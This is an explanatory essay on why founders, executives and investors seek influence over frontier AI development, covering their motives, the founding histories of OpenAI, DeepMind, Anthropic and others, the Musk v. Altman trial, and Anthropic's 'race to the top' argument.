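# Why people seek influence over AI development: racing, accelerationism and proposed checks

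## What is influence over AI development, and why do people seek it?

Influence over AI development is the ability to change which AI systems companies build, how soon they build them and what precautions they take. A fairly small group has most of this influence: the founders and executives of the companies that train the most capable models, the investors and chip suppliers behind them, and some officials and researchers. Many in this group have warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, yet they keep building it, and some give the danger as their reason. Others want advanced AI sooner because they think delay would do more harm than the technology.

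### The companies and the terms

A frontier AI company develops models at or near the highest level of capability. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead a wider field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine companies: the three leaders, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Staying near the frontier is expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

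Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Under either definition, people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, openly talked of AGI's arrival.

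Superintelligence is a stronger idea, meaning AI that is far better than the best human experts in nearly every field. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In a federal memo after that date, the phrase may therefore refer to ordinary software.

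Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 essay that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason for much faster progress since the summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. People who believe this tend to think a few years of influence now could count for more than decades later, because whoever starts the process first may be hard to catch.

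### Ways to gain influence

Money helps, though it is often less use than one might expect.

- Some people found a company. OpenAI's founders presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind, because they feared that one tech giant would monopolize the technology.
- Some fund one. Musk put early money into OpenAI and left after the other founders refused to give him more control. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them.
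- Votes can come apart from money altogether. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with no claim on profits and 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.
- Whoever owns the computers has a hold on whoever needs them. In May 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the owner of xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with a whole data center of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Musk then wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI acted to "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the press release.
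- Key research earns a hearing. Geoffrey Hinton helped invent deep learning, the method behind current AI, and left Google in 2023 to warn about it full time.
- Companies lobby. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, in Massachusetts among other places.
- Ideas travel further than any of this. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes tech leaders for spreading the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Someone who accepts that story has stopped asking whether to build the thing and is only asking who should.

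Outsiders also use the last route. The Future of Life Institute, which controls no shares or chips, publishes its grades to create reputational pressure.

### Steering and speeding up

People who seek influence over AI development may want to change its direction or its speed, and public debate often conflates the two. The essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* separates them by comparing the world to a ship. Rowers try to make the ship go faster by advancing science, technology and growth in general. They believe people with more wealth and capability will mostly use them well, so nobody needs a detailed plan. Steerers try to foresee particular obstacles or destinations and change course accordingly.

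Steering and rowing can happen separately. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That is steering without building a new frontier model. An investor who backs any promising AI company because they believe more technology generally helps people is rowing. Effective accelerationists, an online movement that treats faster AI progress as a moral good, are more or less rowing too. Slowing down can also be steering, if the purpose is to let safety work catch up. Some people want to speed up certain technologies and hold back others until protections exist, so they are neither simply for nor simply against speed.

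Shaping AI and speeding up its development are easy to confuse because frontier companies do both at once. A company that wants to shape the technology by leading the field has to build very capable models, which pushes the field forward whether or not anyone at the company wants that.

Rowing, or advancing growth and technology, has a better record so far than steering, or foreseeing developments and intervening. *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* credits growth and technology with making most lives better over the last couple of centuries, and finds hardly any cases of people foreseeing a development more than ten or twenty years off and successfully intervening. It still favors steering for advanced AI, arguing that the problem is now near enough to foresee and that a dramatic acceleration would be unlike the growth that went well before. That seems a fair reading of thin evidence,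 although it depends on the claim that today's forecasters can see what earlier ones could not.

### The main motives

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists profit, national security, a positive self-image and the desire for power as reasons for building powerful AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) adds scientific progress, the habit of building whatever is technically possible, and the belief that a less scrupulous competitor will otherwise build powerful AI. A motive is useful as an explanation only if it makes some conduct more likely and other conduct less likely, so the table lists both kinds.

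| Motive | Conduct to expect | Conduct that would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI from a worse actor | Staying ahead of the feared rival; accepting limits that bind the rival too | Racing on after the rival has stopped |
| Making AI safer from inside | Paying for safety work that others skip, and sharing it | Dropping safeguards whenever they cost market share |
| Bringing its benefits sooner | Wide, cheap release; effort on medicine and science | Holding back useful, harmless products to protect prices |
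| Ideological commitment | Keeping to the doctrine when it is unpopular or costly | Revising the doctrine as interests change |
| National advantage | Helping domestic firms, even competitors; working with the state | Selling the best systems to the rival country |
| Profit | Following customers; opposing expensive rules | Giving up large sums for no commercial return |
| Status or power | Fighting over votes, titles and credit | Handing control to someone equally careful |

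Most of these motives have been voiced by, or attributed to, real people. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's account of three company leaders. In that account, Amodei believes he must get there "before the reckless do", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a scientist stuck in a race he never wanted, and the purpose of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remains a "mystery". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the national motive when he ruled out a pause because China would not pause. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) describes an ideological motive, warning that some utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce) imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described the overall motive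 as "power".

Several motives in the table (fear of a worse actor, national advantage, profit and love of power) would each make a company try to lead, so an observer can infer very little about a company's motive from that behavior. Anthropic's position on slowing down is similarly ambiguous. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will admit embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with ongoing access, much like employees) on its own, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. Someone afraid of a reckless rival would take that position, and so would someone afraid of losing customers. The two would act differently if the rivals did agree to stop.

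### How to judge evidence about motives

Public statements are plentiful and easy to make. An executive who warns of extinction may be sincere, may be advertising how strong the product is, or may be hoping for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they govern. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the cynical readings are plainly false. His best argument is that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in tech. The warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher.

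This is strong evidence that the fear is real, but it doesn't explain why someone who fears AI would build it. A person can dread a technology and also want to be the one in charge of it.

In the forum post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) argues for ignoring everything the companies say about risk. Their chief executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up. In 2026 they endorsed slowing down and released stronger models soon afterward. This gap between words and conduct doesn't prove bad faith, since a leader who would prefer to go slower but can't trust rivals to follow might release the same models.

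Statements also vary with their audience. Amodei's essay called for slowing the whole field because safety work could not keep up. Mowshowitz found only brief mention of existential risk in the October filing, which was written for investors, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Private records should be better evidence of motives than public statements, because they aren't written for an audience, but they can still be hard to interpret. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many public, including 2017 messages in which OpenAI's leaders worried that Musk "could become a dictator". Those leaders were bargaining with Musk over control of the company at the time, and they could have feared his dictatorship while also wanting to keep control themselves. Opposing lawyers also chose which documents to show. The verdict didn't settle what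 the documents meant. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* explained, and never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Later recollections are even weaker evidence. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser from 2017, recalled proposing a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race and hearing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, keep asking how to raise more money and win, but this is one side's memory of a meeting years earlier.

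Archives also can't settle why someone sought influence, because people drift toward worldviews that justify what they have already chosen to do, usually without noticing. A founder's diary could be honest and still be wrong about the founder's motives.

Costly choices get around some of this. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study in political science, starts from the difficulty that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when others know they have reason to bluff. A price makes bluffing less attractive. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and distinguished four kinds of cost:

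- Tying hands: a public promise, such as a commitment to test models, that is embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for instance on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: payments that continue into the future, such as ongoing accounting for the chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs: money spent at the start that the spender may later recover, as with research into models whose workings people can interpret.

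Some actions are better evidence of motive than others. Research that later makes a product more attractive might appeal to both a safety advocate and a salesman, so it does little to show which motive was behind it. A promise is about as strong as evidence as the penalty for breaking it is severe. Six companies signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, agreeing to audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

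The strongest cases involve people giving up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably forgoing millions, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". These departures are good evidence about Kokotajlo and Coxon but much poorer evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but said he believed the company was trying its best. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about how responsibly Anthropic is behaving than about the danger.

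When a company makes the sacrifice, outsiders often misjudge how much it gave up. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic declined in April 2026 to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic presumably lost sales, but it gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell, and it kept the model. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is also easy to misjudge. Their controlling vote sits in the separate share, so the pledge is decent evidence against greed but almost no evidence against a love of power, since they can give away nearly all their stock and still keep a say in the company.

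Most of these people probably have several motives at once. Someone can fear a reckless rival, enjoy being in charge and expect to become very rich, and have trouble saying which motive drives them. Distinguishing these motives helps predict what people will do when their motives conflict, but it doesn't establish that the result will be safe. OpenAI's founders set out to prevent a monopoly and ended up adding another competitor to the race. Amodei's hero, the physicist Leo Szilard, drafted the letter that launched the American atomic bomb project because he feared a German one, then fought to restrain the bomb's use. Good intentions also don't make up for the lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which Hubinger admitted Anthropic doesn't have yet, even while defending the company's efforts.

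## Why did the founders of leading AI companies start them?

Most founders of the leading AI companies have said, in some form, that they started them because powerful AI was coming anyway and they didn't trust the people in the lead to build it. The evidence for OpenAI is unusually good because the records from Elon Musk's lawsuit include the founders' emails, text messages and one private journal. The evidence for the other companies is weaker because it comes mostly from what their founders later told interviewers.

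### DeepMind, and Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers would talk about AGI in public. They had no rival to keep out, and Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence and then apply it to other scientific problems. Legg already thought the technology might be lethal, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Hassabis has said he sold it to get access to Google's computers and to stop spending his time raising money.

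Musk said he invested in DeepMind mainly to keep an eye on it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, he tried to buy the company so that Google wouldn't get it.

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. As The New York Times reconstructed it, Page described a future in which people merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete, with the best one winning. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called Musk a speciesist, someone who unfairly favors his own species, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw.

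The Times places the quarrel between Musk and Page at Musk's 44th birthday party, but the dates don't quite work. Musk turned 44 on June 28, 2015, and by then he and Sam Altman had been discussing a rival lab for a month. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which fits better. Page seems never to have described it publicly, so the story comes mostly from Musk. But Musk's fear of Google's lab, DeepMind, was real. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would mean one mind ruling the world.

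### OpenAI and the case for beating Google

Altman was running the startup incubator Y Combinator when he emailed Musk on May 25, 2015. He thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would be paid like startup employees. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

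This argument has a gap. Someone can accept that AI is coming and still doubt that another lab would help, because it might also bring AI sooner. Altman dealt with the alternative in a sentence, and nobody in the released emails seriously returns to it. They may well have discussed it elsewhere, since the public record of their conversations is incomplete.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The technology would be used for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. The project was meant to keep Google from deciding on everyone's behalf, but its first design left those decisions to five rich men. Altman also suggested holding back a planned letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way. Musk agreed to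 all of it.

Musk, Altman, Brockman, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Brockman hoped it would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation toward humanity winning. But OpenAI was a competitor from its first day. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Within three months, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or DeepMind would beat it.

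Greed doesn't explain this period well. The standard offer to new staff in early 2016 was a $175,000 salary plus a bonus of $125,000 or the equivalent in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. One recruit was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another had an informal offer there of $1.25 million. Musk gave about $38 million to a charity that could not give him a financial return, although he had promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors didn't.

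OpenAI's founders were less firm about openness than its name suggests. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing everything could help a careless AI developer. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, that "open" meant sharing the benefits, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". A decade later he argued in court that he had donated on condition that the work stay open source.

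### The 2017 dispute over control

OpenAI's founders fell out once they decided they needed far more money. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train. He said researchers lose their train of thought during longer experiments, so the speed of the hardware limits what they can discover. Enough hardware would cost more than donors seemed likely to give. After a meeting that month, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

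A for-profit company has owners, so the founders had to settle who would own it. In September Musk's terms were roughly these:

- More than half the shares. Brockman thought he sounded close to immovable on a stake of 50% to 60%.
- The right to appoint four directors, against three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together.
- The post of chief executive, so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though Musk said he hated being a chief executive.
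- A gradual loss of control. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four seats would be a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and that this would change quickly. But the change would have depended partly on him, because adding a director required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could have kept the board small.

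Sutskever and Brockman had already said their one non-negotiable condition was that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In August, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between the sides, summarized this as a demand for an ironclad agreement. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

On September 20, during the negotiations, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so badly that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk said he didn't want that control, but he had shown in the negotiations that it mattered a great deal to him, and they feared he would keep it once the company was succeeding. They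 said OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. For the same reason, they opposed a company that Musk could choose to rule alone.

They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with standing up to Musk when they had been ready to drop the question of control. But they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because they didn't understand what he was trying to maximize. He also wanted the title of chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions and was why they hadn't pushed harder on control.

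Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with the nonprofit. The next day Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think.

By then the founders distrusted one another as they had first distrusted Google. The emails don't prove that the talk of dictatorship was only a cover for ambition, and Musk may have sincerely believed that AGI was safer with him than with Hassabis. That belief is hard to distinguish from wanting control, perhaps even for the person who holds it, and the other founders had no way to check.

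Musk left OpenAI partly because of the quarrel and partly, it seems, because he expected it to fail. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic change. Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", and Musk forwarded the suggestion, calling it exactly right. The others didn't take it up, and Musk left the board that February. In December he put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to Google, without a dramatic change, at 0%, adding "Not 1%".

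### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had paid for into a business. Much of the new evidence was about money. The most revealing part was Brockman's journal, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted at length in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), which let the case go to trial.

In September 2017, Brockman described the negotiation as the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the leader he would choose. He then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both their freedom to choose and the economics.

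The November entries are more damaging. By then, Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they were staying with the nonprofit. After discussing the future with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to steal the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions.

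OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, thirteen months after Musk left the board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, had seen OpenAI's commercial plans a year earlier. He wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, since he couldn't imagine they had given money to gather talent for a closed, for-profit company.

When Brockman testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given OpenAI's nonprofit most of his stake, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported was worth almost $30 billion. Brockman had put in no money of his own, according to Newsday (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reported that he had closer financial ties to Altman than the public had known. Musk's side contrasted all this with the founding documents, which,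 as The Information noted, ruled out organizing OpenAI for anyone's private gain.

This is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich in 2017 and knew he was not being fully frank with Musk. It is much weaker evidence about why he helped start OpenAI two years earlier, when no one could own a stake in it. He did not entirely hide his wish for money, since he and Sutskever had admitted to a version of it in "Honest Thoughts" the same month. The journal also records a moral objection to what Musk accused him of, which suggests that money was not his only concern.

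Altman's motives are harder to explain by money. He told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI. The trial evidence against him was more about trust. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified by video that Altman had sown distrust among senior leaders and deceived them, though she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Her testimony resembles what Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017, and it helps explain why the board briefly removed Altman in 2023.

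OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk's own motives, arguing that he had sued to help xAI, the competing company he launched in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. Under cross-examination, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. He had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. His request that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him is evidence that he did not sue for the money, but a huge judgment would have hurt a competitor whoever collected it.

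### What the court decided

Musk's complaint began with 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial and that two claims remained. These were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust (a binding duty to use his gifts for the purpose he gave them for) and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). As The Decoder (2026) pointed out, the jury answered only the questions about timing on its verdict form, so it never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman wrongly got rich.

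The judge's earlier rulings don't settle the question either. In 2025, Musk asked her to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and noted evidence that Musk had considered taking OpenAI for-profit himself. In January 2026 she wrote that Brockman's notes could be read to suggest an intent to deceive. This was not a finding that he had deceived anyone, because at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side resisting dismissal.

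The verdict implies that the jury thought Musk had discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, years before he sued, because a time limit of this kind runs from that point. Altman had sent him proposed terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither. When news of the company broke, he asked Altman only to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Musk's lawyers replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and hadn't told him that it was moving nearly all its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

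Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. By early December 2026, there was no public report that he had filed. The wider case remains open. On July 1, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Federal appeals usually wait for a final judgment on every claim, which may explain the delay. In mid-July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported an appeal in a different lawsuit.

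### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by a group who had lost confidence in OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and started the company with six colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had his own view of how to build the technology carefully and what makes a company trustworthy, and that it is more productive to leave and try this with people you trust than to argue with someone else's vision. He rejected the common explanation that the split was over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He also said that if Anthropic did well, other companies would copy it, an idea he calls the "race to the top". There is no archive like OpenAI's to check his account against.

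Musk incorporated another AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. In April he told Tucker Carlson that he would build a truth-seeking alternative to OpenAI and Google. In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. Altman had made nearly the same argument in May 2015, but Musk now included OpenAI among those who shouldn't get there first.

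Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its one goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its work would be insulated from short-term commercial pressure. This read as a criticism of companies that release a new chatbot every few months. By April 2025 investors valued the company at about $32 billion, though it had nothing for sale. Meta reportedly tried to buy it, failed, and hired Gross instead.

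OpenAI was founded in response to Google, Anthropic in response to OpenAI, xAI in response to both, and Safe Superintelligence at least partly in response to OpenAI. Each new company then needed the same scarce researchers and chips as the companies it distrusted. Merging would have avoided this competition. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised to merge with a like-minded organization if that would prevent a race, even at the expense of its investors' returns. According to Axios, the trial confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed merging during Altman's brief removal in 2023, but they did not merge.

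### How much does distrust explain?

One reason for doubt is that technical people often leave companies to start competitors without any aim of saving the world. Eight employees left the physicist William Shockley in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and Fairchild alumni later founded Intel and AMD. Young industries with scarce talent tend to produce breakaway companies, so the breakaways alone prove little about fear of AI. The case that distrust motivated the founders has to rest on what they wrote at the time.

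Meta doesn't fit the pattern. Mark Zuckerberg set up its AI lab in 2013, two years before Altman's email, inside an existing company that had an obvious use for the research. He wasn't afraid of the technology either, and in 2016 a reporter asked Musk to respond to Zuckerberg's description of Musk's fears as "hysterical". Zuckerberg's distrust, such as it was, was commercial. In 2024 he said that Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta's products, and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Meta's enormous spending to stay near the frontier shows that a company can join the race without anyone there believing they are saving humanity from a worse developer.

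DeepMind only partly fits the pattern of starting a company out of fear of a rival, since its founders feared the technology before they had a rival to fear. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has talked mostly about curiosity and about China doing its own original research. Mistral's founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to build a European company with openly available models. Their objection to American firms becoming more closed was hardly a fear of dictatorship.

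The dates when these companies were founded help to compare distrust with money as a motive. If money were the main motive, founders should have arrived after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it clear that AI models could earn a lot of it. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all date from 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded earlier, when the expected reward for starting an AGI lab was much less obvious and the founders had well-paid alternatives. Distrust, together with a belief in AGI that most investors didn't yet share, seems to explain those two better. Musk's motives for starting xAI are close to impossible to separate. He had worried about Google for a decade, but he had also just seen OpenAI, which he had left, reach a value of $20 billion. In October 2022 he complained to Altman that this was a "bait and switch".

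Money also explains what happened to these companies after their founding better than it explains why they were founded. Nobody in the 2015 emails was planning to get rich from OpenAI. The founders later decided that AGI needed expensive hardware and that donors wouldn't pay for it, so they turned to investors, who expect a return. Founders with better motives would have needed the same hardware. Once there were shares to divide, Brockman began wondering about making a billion dollars.

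OpenAI's founders deserve some credit on their goal of keeping Google from controlling AGI alone. That fear was reasonable in 2015, because Google had bought the leading lab and could outspend everyone. Musk, who knew the competition well, gave OpenAI no chance. Google has no monopoly today, and OpenAI is a large part of the reason. But Musk also wanted the power of AI to be widely distributed, out of the hands of any one company or person. A handful of companies hold it instead, and several are run by people who once worked with the head of another and either left or tried to remove him.

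## Can joining the race make it safer?

The distrust that led people to start OpenAI and Anthropic also supports an argument that a new AI company can make the world safer. Anthropic's version, which Lawfare quotes, is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet". The argument needs four premises:

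1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. The risk of disaster depends partly on who builds it and how.
3. This company would build it more carefully than its rivals.
4. The company's presence won't speed up the field so much that it cancels the benefit.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, criticizes the claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he blamed the AI companies for creating the race they complain about. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The best reply is that no single company could have prevented the race by staying out. OpenAI and Google, for example, would have carried on in 2021 even if Anthropic had never existed.

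That reply seems right, but it leaves out timing. Few people in 2021 knew how to train the largest language models, and Anthropic's founders may have sped up the arrival of advanced AI by taking that knowledge to a new competitor.

The premise that care makes a difference is easier to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of building AI are not fixed. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone will hold it back when something looks wrong.

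A pessimist can accept all this and still doubt that joining the race makes it much safer. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the most careful company may be only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe than the least careful. Amodei replies that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### The race to the top

Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to get rivals to adopt them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. So his argument doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic finishing first. He claims the company can make the whole industry's AI less risky than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

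Amodei describes hiring in more detail than any other mechanism. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He writes that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and companies don't want to lose them, but it is Amodei's own account of what happened inside companies he doesn't run. The pressure also works only for practices that candidates know about, and only on companies that want the same candidates.

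Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Axios reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's app had risen to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This is decent evidence that customers will reward a public act of principle, but weaker evidence that they will reward safety in general, because downloading an app takes little effort and customers can't see most safety work. For example, someone choosing a chatbot can't easily find out how hard each company looked for signs of deception.

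Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use the company's published risk analyses to oversee the industry. A university could do some of this work without joining the race. The argument for doing it inside a frontier company is that researchers need to study the newest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares alignment research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

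He admits that there is a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though not quite as powerfully. If the loss of influence is small, a careful company might do better to stay slightly behind and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry. The best reply is probably that a company can't choose its position so precisely. One that plans to be second may end up fifth, with fewer customers and recruits and little influence over other companies.

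### Have rivals copied safer practices?

The best-known example is the frontier safety policy, in which a company sets out how it will test for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In its own review, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed and say many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to Anthropic's later changes to its commitments but agrees that Anthropic got OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks.

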